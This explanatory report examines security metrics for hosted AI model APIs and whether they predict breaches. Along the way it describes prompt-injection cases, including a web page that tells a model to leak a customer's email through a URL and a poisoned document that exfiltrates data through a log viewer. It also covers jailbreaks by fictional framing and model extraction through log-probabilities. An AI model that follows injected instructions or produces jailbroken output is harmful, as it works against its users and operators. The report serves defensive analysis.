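# Security metrics for hosted AI model APIs and whether they predict security

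## How a hosted model API works and how it can fail

A hosted model API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to an AI model that runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest providers. Few organisations have the chips, data and engineering staff that a large language model needs, so most rent access to one. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of these services and found that different areas of the research assume different attackers. Researchers who study jailbreaks, for instance, assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while those who study encrypted computation assume a provider that snoops.

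A security metric is a number, grade or status that someone produces by a stated procedure and others use to judge how secure a service is. Examples include counts of published flaws, certificates and scores on attack tests. Each metric covers only part of the service, so whether a good result predicts fewer successful attacks later depends partly on which part it covers.

### The model, the API and the product

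The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the rules for computing with them. Other software has to load the model, feed it text and return its output. The API is that software plus everything that lets customers use it, such as key checks, usage limits and billing. ChatGPT is a chat application that OpenAI builds on its own models, and a travel company might build a support assistant on the same models through the API. OpenAI, as the provider, would control the weights, the serving systems and the interface. The travel company, as the developer, would write the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), choose which documents to add and decide which tools the model may use.

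An application can be insecure even when the API it uses works as designed, for example if a developer gives an assistant too much access to a mailbox. Results from testing ChatGPT may not apply to the API alone, because ChatGPT has its own filters and system prompt.

### One request, from key to log

Suppose the travel company's assistant receives an email from a traveller who wants to move a booking, and passes it to the model.

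The request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the paying customer. The provider treats any request with a working key as the customer's, so anyone who has the key can run up bills or break rules in the customer's name. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants, accusing them of stealing customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It also reported that Microsoft had found that someone scraped the keys from public websites. The group then altered what the services could do and resold the access, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Keys often become public because programmers leave them in code that they publish. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, found that leaks of keys for the Chinese provider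 DeepSeek grew by 2,179% in a year. A login to the provider's web console is usually more useful to an attacker than a key, because it may let them create new keys and read stored conversations.

The provider's gateway software checks the key, enforces limits on volume and counts tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. An error in the key check could let one customer use or read what belongs to another. The gateway also controls how much detail the API returns with each answer. Some APIs have returned log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each next token was, which helped people who wanted to copy the model. Other attackers want to waste money. Zhou and colleagues describe inputs that keep a model generating until it hits its length limit, at the expense of whoever pays for the request.

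An input filter then checks for requests that the provider's rules forbid. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a detector that takes little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that examines the question and answer together. An attacker who gets past the filter must still get the model to answer, and the model has itself been trained to refuse such requests.

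The model receives the system prompt, the traveller's email and any documents the assistant has fetched as a single sequence of tokens. Developers intend these parts to carry different authority, but Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces this. An attacker who can get text into the sequence can try to take over the task. A user can also try to make the model answer requests it should refuse, recite its training data or reveal the system prompt, which many developers regard as a trade secret.

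An assistant that can only write text can do harm only by giving a bad answer, but one with tools can also act on other systems. OpenAI's developer documentation lists ready-made connections to Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, and developers can add other companies' servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. Anyone who takes control of the model can use the permissions it has through these connections. OpenAI warns that it has not verified the outside servers, that they may contain hidden instructions, and that their tools may change behaviour after a developer connects them. It advises developers to require approval for sensitive actions and to split work so that no request has access to both the web and private records. These precautions do not eliminate the risk, and OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *Elevated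 Risk labels* that the industry's defences do not yet fully address prompt injection through some network features.

An output filter checks the model's answer on its way back to the user. Attackers try to defeat it by having the model disguise harmful content as something bland, so Anthropic moved to judging the answer alongside the question. Encrypted replies can also leak information when a service streams them token by token, as many do. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, Weiss and colleagues used only the sizes of encrypted packets to reconstruct 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and to infer the topic of 55%.

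To save computing, providers cache the intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. A request that reuses them is faster and costs less, so someone can test a guess about how another person's prompt begins by submitting it and checking for the difference. Gu and colleagues (also in Zhou and colleagues' review) audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users. OpenAI now states that organisations never share caches, and Anthropic, on its own API, also separates the caches of workspaces within an organisation. Neither rule by itself separates the users of one developer's product, and OpenAI suggests that developers give each user a separate cache key. Resellers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Fahey (2026) asks in *CacheProbe* whether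 OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, in effect pools its users' caches by sending their traffic through shared credentials.

The last step is logging. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and some features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. This makes some misuse harder to detect because, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges, it becomes visible only across several requests. An attacker who gains access to the logs may get weeks of conversations at once. The page that displays the logs can also leak data. PromptArmor, a security firm, showed that a poisoned document could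 insert an image link into an assistant's answer. When a developer later opened the log to review that answer, the page loaded the image and sent data to the attacker.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and five kinds of failure

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data or behaviour changes without permission) or availability (the service stops). In the log-viewer case, the unsafe log page was a vulnerability. An exploit is the input, program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case the poisoned document. An incident is a successful attack on a live service or its customers, so a researcher's demonstration on their own account does not count. The number of vulnerabilities that a provider publishes in a year would be a metric.

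In an *account or tenant breach*, an attacker gets another customer's access or crosses the separation between tenants, the customers who share the provider's machines. This can happen without any flaw in the provider's systems, as it did with the stolen Azure keys.

In a *data leak*, someone receives prompts, answers, stored files or training data that they have no right to. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that made ChatGPT output training data at about 150 times the normal rate.

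*Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is only a small part of a model, but providers still restricted the features that made the attack possible.

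In a *prompt injection* attack, instructions hidden in material that a model reads make it act against its user or operator. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the company's sales database and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the address, even if the database tool is read-only.

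A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a weapon might get them by asking for a scene in a novel that includes them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but the victim in the sales-database example. Terminology varies, and Zhou and colleagues also use the term "direct" prompt injection when a user overrides the developer's instructions.

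One attack can involve several of these kinds of failure. The log-viewer exploit was a prompt injection that caused a data leak, and the resellers in Microsoft's case first breached accounts and then bypassed safeguards. Any count of failures by kind therefore depends on how such attacks are classified.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

Companies disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security failure or only a failure of content policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted them as eligible reports, while nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction accepted it. The numbers are small because most vendors' policies do not mention AI flaws.

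NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for excluding jailbreaks. It proposes two tests, which are whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model. NVIDIA argues that a jailbreak nearly always fails both, because the model is applying its parameters as trained, every model of its type is susceptible, and the fault lies with an application that did not catch the hostile input. Google's reasons, which Piao and colleagues quote, are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a full fix may not be feasible. OpenAI's older bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd also excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

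Others treat jailbreaks as security flaws. Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, one that works consistently across a wide range of topics, "a type of vulnerability in AI systems" and pays for reports of new ones. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for generative AI flaws, lists guardrails among a model's security boundaries in its *Program Scope*, though it pays $500 to $1,000 for a guardrail jailbreak and $15,000 for disclosure of weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that because the provider promises that the model will refuse certain requests, keeping that promise against hostile users is a security property.

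Whether a problem can be fixed seems a poor test of whether it is a security problem. Floods of junk traffic have no complete remedy either, yet security teams still treat the resulting outages as their responsibility. Google's argument about victims is stronger, since a person who jailbreaks a model in a private session takes nothing from another customer, but it does not address the people outside the conversation whom the safeguards are meant to protect.

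The distinction between security and safety problems is not fixed, even for prompt injection. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that accepts prompt injection by a third party if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks except in private campaigns on particular harms. xAI directs both prompt injection and jailbreaks to its safety team and limits its security bounty to product flaws. So a company that excludes jailbreaks from its security figures can accurately report that its open flaws have fallen to zero while the number of jailbreaks grows.

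### How a hosted service differs from installed software

Many familiar security metrics come from installed software, which runs on the customer's own machine. Each copy has a version number, and researchers can take it apart. When the vendor announces a flaw and ships a patch, each customer decides when to install it.

Outsiders cannot inspect a hosted model in this way. They see only text, token counts and response times, and a customer cannot tell from individual answers whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper model or miscounted the tokens. Statistical tests help a little. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (API addresses that each serve a model) at nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models. At 11 endpoints, the distribution of outputs differed from that produced by Meta's own weights. The comparison was possible only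 because Meta had released those weights. With a closed model, an outsider can at best compare current answers with earlier ones.

Customers cannot patch the service. They could deploy 20 of the 50 defences in Zhou and colleagues' review without the provider's help, mostly by changing what they send or adding checks around the model. The other 30, including every cryptographic and hardware mechanism, need the provider's help. While 64% of the attack and measurement studies included a live commercial service in their tests, only 30% of the defence studies did, so much of the evidence that a defence works comes from models that researchers ran themselves.

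The full system behind a hosted model API may have no public version number. OpenAI offers dated snapshots of some models, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but that name identifies only the model, not the filters, gateway or cache around it. A customer who repeats an attack test after six months and gets a better score may be unable to tell which part of the system changed.

Finally, a provider can fix a flaw in its own systems without anyone outside hearing of it. Such a fix protects every customer at once, but the public record is less complete because publication depends on the provider's choices and on the rules for giving flaws public identifiers. The log-viewer flaw became public because PromptArmor wrote about it, and OpenAI confirmed it after seeing the article. If an OpenAI engineer had found it first, the company could have fixed it quietly, and no outside count of vulnerabilities would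 have included it.

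## What it takes for a security measure to predict anything

A customer who picks a provider for its better security score is predicting that this provider will suffer fewer successful attacks than the others. Medical researchers make similar predictions about patients and have developed detailed methods for checking whether a score supports them. These methods apply to security with few changes, although security data are much scarcer.

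### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it on an unchanged service gives about the same result. If two assessors apply the same checklist to a provider in the same week and arrive at 62 and 88 out of 100, the score depends too much on the assessor to be much use for forecasting. Reliability isn't enough, though, because a measure can give the same result every time and still be unrelated to security, like the number of letters in a provider's name.

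Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to represent. Nobody can observe security directly, so every metric relies on something observable that is supposed to correlate with it. That correlation may be weak. For example, a count of published vulnerabilities partly reflects how hard people looked for them, and a questionnaire about login rules may capture what a provider's policy requires rather than what its engineers do.

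Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure taken now forecasts an outcome observed later, which researchers call the criterion. A measure can have predictive validity without much construct validity. For example, a provider's headcount doesn't measure security, but it might forecast breaches fairly well because a large company has more accounts to steal and attracts more attackers. Conversely, an accurate measure of how well a provider encrypts its stored files would forecast little if most intruders logged in with stolen credentials and the system decrypted the files for them. A customer choosing a provider mainly needs predictive validity, but an engineer deciding what to fix also needs construct validity, because reducing headcount would not make the service safer.

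### Ranking providers and estimating their risk

A measure can rank providers correctly and still give badly wrong probabilities. Statisticians call the ability to rank correctly "discrimination" and often express it as a C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines this by taking every possible pair of one individual who had the outcome and one who did not, and finding the share of pairs in which the first had the higher predicted risk. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 providers a 10% chance of an incident, about five should have one.

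*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease that other researchers had checked on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with C-statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2-2011 would have selected.

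The ranking may be enough for a customer who has already decided to rent a model and is choosing among three providers. An insurer setting a premium needs the probability, and so does a hospital deciding whether to send patient records to any provider. A letter grade doesn't give a probability, so nobody can check its calibration until someone states what risk a B stands for.

### Setting up a test

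A proper test begins by recording every provider's score on one date. Rating firms can lower a score after a breach becomes public, so comparing current scores with past breaches can produce a strong correlation even if the scores predict nothing.

The tester must also define the criterion before the observation period starts. "Serious incident" might mean a confirmed intrusion that exposed other customers' prompts, files or keys, but the tester still has to decide whether to count a customer's key stolen from a public website when nothing on the provider's side failed. If any successful jailbreak counts, probably every provider has an incident every year, so no measure can rank them by outcome. If only the theft of a model's weights counts, there may be no incidents. A tester who settles these questions after seeing the results can make almost any measure look good or bad. The definition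 also needs a source of evidence and a cut-off for late discoveries, for example counting only incidents that occurred during the year and became public within six months of its end. Ideally, whoever decides whether an incident qualifies does not know the provider's score.

Next, the tester follows all the providers for the same period, including those that are not breached, because the breached ones alone can make a useless score look predictive. Suppose three of the four breached providers had poor scores, but so did 12 of the 16 unbreached ones. Poor scores were equally common in both groups, at 75%, so the score did not predict breaches.

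Finally, the tester checks whether the measure predicts better than something simple and cheap to measure, such as the provider's size. An expensive assessment that predicts no better than the number of customers may still help engineers, but it doesn't improve the forecast.

### Twenty providers and four incidents

Suppose a rating firm assesses 20 providers on 1 January and flags six as high-risk. Over the next year, four of the 20 have a serious incident, including three of the six the firm had flagged.

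| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The sensitivity of the rating, the share of incidents it caught, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The share of flags that were right is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The firm classified 16 of the 20 providers correctly, but predicting no incidents at all would have given the same result. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most providers have no incident during the year.

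The C-statistic is based on 4 × 16 = 64 pairs. The rating orders 39 of them correctly and 3 wrongly, and the other 22 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 50/64, or 0.78, which is a little better than either heart model. The C-statistic does not measure calibration. If the firm had announced a 90% risk for each flagged provider and 30% for each of the rest, the ranking would be the same, but the forecast would imply between nine and ten incidents when there were four.

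With only four incidents, the 75% is a weak guide to the rating's performance in other years. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If the true sensitivity were at the lower end, the rating would catch three or more of four incidents only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the rating would catch three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a rating that misses four incidents in five and with one that misses almost none. Even this wide range assumes that the incidents were independent. If all four attackers exploited the same flaw in a shared piece of software, there was in effect one incident.

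Flagging six providers at random would catch at least three of the four that had incidents about 6% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result if the rating was the only one tested and was chosen in advance. But a researcher who tried 20 worthless ratings on the same data should expect about one of them to do this well. The comparison with size is even more fragile. If the six largest providers included two of the four that had incidents, the rating's whole advantage over size would come from one company.

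The small number of incidents is a bigger problem than the small number of providers. *External validation of clinical prediction models* explains that, for outcomes that either happen or do not, researchers often treat the number of events as the effective sample size. Here that is 4, not 20. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large set of patient records. They concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. At four incidents a year, reaching 100 would take 25 years.

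Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such thresholds as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. In a simulation, they took a model of deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and drew 100 random samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events in each. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the samples. A correct model could easily have looked wrong, even though each sample had ten times as many events as the provider example.

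Even four incidents can rule out extreme claims. If the rating had caught none of them, the exact interval for its sensitivity would run from 0 to about 60%, which is inconsistent with a claim of 90%. Testers could collect more events by counting lesser incidents, but a measure that predicts minor leaks may not predict major breaches.

### Why even a careful test can mislead

Some breaches go undiscovered. If four of the 14 unflagged providers also had serious intrusions that year and never noticed, the rating caught only three of eight incidents, and its sensitivity was 38%, not 75%. The error may also be systematic. A provider that searches its logs thoroughly will find more intrusions than one that hardly looks, so a rating that gives credit for good monitoring may seem to give higher scores to providers with more breaches.

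Providers also differ in how often and how seriously people attack them. Suppose a well-known provider faces 1,000 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, while an obscure one faces ten attempts with a 2% chance each. If the attempts are independent, the well-known provider has a 63% chance of at least one breach and the obscure one 18%, although each attack on the obscure one is 20 times as likely to work. A measure of how hard each provider is to break into would correctly rank the well-known one higher, but that ranking would be wrong as a forecast of which provider is less likely to be breached. A customer worried about its data cares about the total risk, while an engineer comparing defences wants the risk per attempt, which requires an estimate of the number of attempts. Adjusting for provider size helps only to the extent that attackers choose targets by size.

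Hosted services change after someone measures them. An assessor might examine an API in January, when it only returns text. In March the provider lets the model read customers' mailboxes, and in June an attacker steals messages through that feature. The January score may have been accurate for the January service. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that "all security claims have a lifetime", since each claim concerns a particular system and attacker model, either of which may need revision. Medical models have the same problem. Riley and colleagues call for a new check of the covid-19 model because vaccines and other interventions arrived after its development. A shorter observation period would reduce the problem for API providers, but a provider with four incidents a year would average only one during a three-month test.

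A measure can also become less predictive because people start to use it. If customers compare providers by the average time they take to close a vulnerability report, a provider could cut its average from 30 days to five by closing difficult reports as duplicates, without repairing flaws any faster. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A test done before customers paid attention to the measure would not reveal the problem. Honest use can also make a measure look less accurate. If a flagged provider fixes the weakness and has no incident, the warning counts as a false alarm, even though it may have prevented a breach.

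### Herley's argument about unfalsifiable claims

All of this assumes that evidence can count against a security claim. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no evidence can count against a large class of these claims.

1. To call a system secure is to say that bad outcomes will not happen to it, with no end date.
2. A bad outcome shows that a system was insecure, but a quiet period does not show that it was secure, because the attack may still be to come.
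3. Nobody can therefore ever observe that a system is secure.
4. To refute the claim that every system without some safeguard X is insecure, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks X.
5. By step 3 nobody can do that, so no observation can refute the claim.

Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. This does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since someone may guess it tomorrow. The same argument can defend claims that a system is insecure or that a safeguard is necessary, but not the claim that a system is secure, which one successful attack refutes.

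Herley then considers several alternatives. A company can define security as meeting a list of goals and check whether it meets them, but it can never show by observation that the goals were necessary for avoiding harm. It can define a system as insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, but nobody can observe that something is impossible. Mathematical proof does not help either, because a proof about a real system depends on assumptions about attackers. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of a 128-bit key, which seems more secure than a 64-bit one. If "more secure" just means longer, the statement is true by definition. It predicts outcomes only if attackers try to guess keys, because a longer key doesn't stop a thief from copying it.

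A more modest claim is that X *improves* security. A study could compare people who use X with people who don't, but if the results are the same, a defender of X has several replies. X may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare to show up in the study. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. Each reply may be correct, but if a defender can always give one of them, no result could count against X.

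Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which X should make a visible difference. Setting a time limit also removes the basic asymmetry. A prediction that a provider will have a breach can be refuted only if it has a deadline, as in "this provider will have a confirmed breach by 31 December". The argument therefore does not rule out the 20-provider test, which has a deadline and a defined criterion. It does depend on people recognising a bad outcome when it occurs, which is doubtful for hosted services because breaches can go undiscovered. Within those limits, the main obstacle to testing a rating is the shortage of incidents, which is a practical problem rather than a logical one.

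The argument is stronger against lists of required safeguards, because new attacks can justify adding an item but no observation can justify removing one. Herley notes that following the common advice to use a different password for every account would mean memorising 4,525 random bits for 100 accounts with moderately strong passwords, about as hard as learning 1,362 digits of pi. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in security*, argues that the resulting accumulation of unproven controls is itself becoming a danger, citing the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024. Dekker also doubts that anyone can calculate cyber risk except over short periods and in small, well-defined systems. Herley is more optimistic and considers probabilities very useful in practice, because real attackers have limited knowledge and must spend resources to change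 methods.

In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to the philosophy behind this line of argument. They mainly criticise Herley and van Oorschot's paper, which they think relies on an outdated idea of science as the attempt to refute logical statements. Meteorologists cannot create hurricanes and palaeontologists cannot cause extinctions, but both do science through what Spring and colleagues call structured observation. Case studies, natural experiments and explanations of how something works all count as evidence, as do randomised trials where possible.

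This is useful advice when there are only four incidents to study. If the rating firm had flagged three providers for careless key handling, and attackers then entered all three with stolen keys, that would be much better evidence for the rating than three breaches with unrelated causes, even though the table would be identical. The objection is weaker as an answer to Herley's 2016 paper. Herley explicitly declines to say whether falsifiability marks the boundary of science, and the practical complaint, that people who cannot discover their mistakes will keep making them, does not depend on the answer. Herley and van Oorschot also reject the excuse that adaptive opponents make security a special case, and insist that researchers judge a model by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions look.

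### Verendel's survey and the replies

An earlier survey, Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), examined whether researchers had checked their predictions. It reviewed a large part of the work published between 1981 and 2008 that tried to express security in numbers, and classified it by criteria including its assumptions and how researchers had validated it. The methods came from computer science, economics and reliability theory, the study of how machines fail. Verendel found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of them were valid for systems in real use, because few researchers had compared them with data or with each other. Many of the assumptions came from other fields and had little empirical support in security. Verendel used "weak" to mean untested, and did not claim that measuring security was impossible.

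Adam Shostack, a security author, replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* that the hypothesis was too broad to test. No number correctly represents a person's health, but doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. Shostack suggested narrower claims about security, such as that measurement can help make breaches of confidentiality less severe. For hosted models, that would mean testing whether a particular measure predicts, for example, theft of stored conversations, rather than seeking a single score for security as a whole. However, each narrower criterion leaves fewer incidents to count.

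Readers of Shostack's post were less hopeful about researchers' habits. One, Russell, had asked many researchers why they did not do stronger work, and reported answers such as "I leave it to someone else to develop empirical tests". Another, who signed as Cormac and was apparently Herley, predicted that anyone who repeated the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

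## Vulnerability counts for ordinary software

The simplest possible predictor of attacks on a product is the number of vulnerabilities reported in it. Public records of vulnerabilities go back to 1999, and buyers, journalists and researchers use them to compare vendors. Most of the research covers operating systems, browsers and web servers with public source code, so its findings apply to hosted models only by analogy.

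### From a flaw to a public record

Suppose a researcher finds that a web server program lets strangers run commands on the machine. The researcher asks for a CVE identifier, usually from the program's vendor. Many vendors are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first right to decide whether to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the identifier.

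A vendor has more freedom over a flaw it found itself. The rules recommend, but do not require, that it disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that calls for action by others. Many flaws in hosted services do not meet this condition. If no one is going to disclose the flaw, the rules forbid giving it an identifier.

The CNA also decides how many identifiers to assign. It should give two bugs separate identifiers if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other, and assign only one if it cannot tell. Several products that contain the same faulty code share an identifier. CNAs can later merge, split or withdraw identifiers, so counts for past years can change.

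The CNA must publish a record within 72 hours of making an identifier public. The record must give at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. A copy usually reaches the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within an hour. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, then adds details, a step it calls enrichment. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst reads the public references, assigns the flaw a type from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, adds a severity score if the record lacks one, and lists the affected products in a form that software can search. A colleague checks the result before publication.

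### How a severity score works

Most severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 combines eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The analyst picks a level for each metric, and the standard sets the weights.

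The web server flaw gets the worst level for everything except scope, which stays unchanged. High damage has a weight of 0.56, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the three kinds of damage like this:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The weights for a network attack, low complexity, no privileges and no user action are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85:

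Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8. If a user had to click on something first, the last weight would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.8.

The formula has changed between versions. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone read parts of a server's memory but not alter anything. The sum above gives Heartbleed a score of 7.5, based on high damage to confidentiality and none elsewhere. Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, pointed out that version 2 gave it only 5.0.

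People also rate the same flaw differently. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025), one software vendor's component ratings matched those of NIST's analysts in 140 of 264 cases, or 53%. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, matched them in 237 of 256 cases, or 93%, in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025). A few disagreements can change a score substantially. For one flaw listed in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/23/2026* (2026), the security company Patchstack rated the damage to confidentiality as none and the damage to integrity and availability as low, which gives a score of 6.5. NIST's analyst found nothing that would limit the damage to confidentiality or integrity and rated both high, which gives at least 9.1.

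A severity-weighted count adds up the severity scores of a product's published flaws, or counts only the flaws that score above a threshold such as 9.0. This improves on the raw count, because one flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine may matter more than several minor ones. But it still covers only the flaws that someone found and published.

### What the published number leaves out

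A published count is the product of three quantities:

published count = flaws present × share found × share of those published

Suppose vendors A and B sell similar products, and each fixes every flaw it finds.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present at the start | 100 | 400 |
| Found and fixed | 40 (40%) | 40 (10%) |
| Published | 40 (100%) | 10 (25%) |
| Flaws left | 60 | 360 |

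By published count, B looks four times as safe as A, but B's customers run a product with six times as many unfixed flaws. Weighting the flaws by severity does not correct this. Even if all ten of B's published flaws scored the maximum of 10, B's total would be 100, and A's would be higher if its 40 flaws averaged more than 2.5.

A customer can't work backwards from the count either, because the equation has three unknowns. A count of 10 would also fit a vendor that started with 10 flaws, found and published them all, and has none left.

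The share of flaws that is published varies a good deal. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, collected 263 flaws that the developers of the operating system OpenBSD fixed between 1998 and 2020. Just over half, 136, had no CVE identifier. For Firefox, 175 identifiers each covered more than one flaw. A year's total also keeps growing after the year ends. Jericho, in *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target*, reported that in January 2013 the commercial database VulnDB held 8,822 flaws disclosed in 2012, of which CVE covered 54%. Almost eight years later it held 10,856 for the same year, 23% more, because its staff had kept searching old change logs and bug trackers.

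The share of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people look, which outsiders rarely see. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers roughly tripled the number of changes they made each month, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by that count, the library got worse just when people finally examined it properly. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and to the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. We would expect this if effort drives the counts, but a rise in known flaws could also bring in more people to fix them.

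### Meneely's case against counting fixes

Andrew Meneely, who has spent a career studying the NVD, argues in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* (Communications of the ACM) that people confuse the number of flaws fixed with the number present. Meneely asks readers to choose between two aeroplanes after meeting their mechanics. One mechanic describes a 1,000-point checklist and reports no problems. The other has a record of every repair from the past ten years, including how she found each fault, how she thinks it arose and what the team did to prevent another. Most people would presumably choose the second plane, but anyone who takes more fixes as a sign of less secure software would, by the same reasoning, choose the first.

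The story is persuasive partly because her records show how she searches and what she changed afterwards, as well as how many repairs she made. A count of 40 repairs alone could come from her or from someone who keeps patching a badly built aircraft. So the argument is a reason not to treat a high count as evidence of poor security, but it doesn't support treating one as evidence of good security.

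Meneely also points out that a fix describes a flaw that is gone, so it is evidence both that the software had flaws and that the process for removing them works. Incentives also matter, because engineers who suffer for admitting mistakes will stop admitting them. At a workshop, Meneely asked a developer what it would have taken for someone on the team to find a particular old flaw in Tomcat. The developer listed the steps, from convincing colleagues that the problem was real to getting management to approve a new release, and could not imagine anyone in the organisation taking them.

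Meneely instead measures how often a project repeats its mistakes. *Type recidivism* is the share of a project's reported flaws whose type had already occurred in that project. Similar ratios cover flaws in parts of the code that had flaws before, and flaws from programmers whose earlier code had flaws. A project with no reported flaws gets no score, because the denominator is zero, so a vendor can't score well by finding nothing.

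This ratio is also biased. It rises as reports accumulate, because the catalogue of types is limited and nearly all reports end up being repeats. In the data that Shi and colleagues collected, OpenBSD has 71 flaws with a recorded type, spread over 14 types. If the first flaw of each type counts as new, the other 57, or 80%, are repeats. Firefox has 1,259 flaws in 41 types, so 97% are repeats. Firefox would have needed about 248 types to match OpenBSD's figure. Much of the gap therefore comes from the number of reports, which Meneely wanted to avoid relying on. Using only the latest 50 reports from each project would reduce the bias.

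Good practice can also make the ratio worse. Suppose an engineer finds an integer overflow (a number too large for the space the program reserves for it), searches all the code for others and reports six more. Six of the seven are repeats, even though Meneely recommends this kind of comprehensive review. The ratio for individual programmers seems riskier still, since it could easily become a reason to punish people for honest reports. Meneely offers all three metrics as aids to engineers and presents no data on whether they predict attacks.

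### Counts over time within one product

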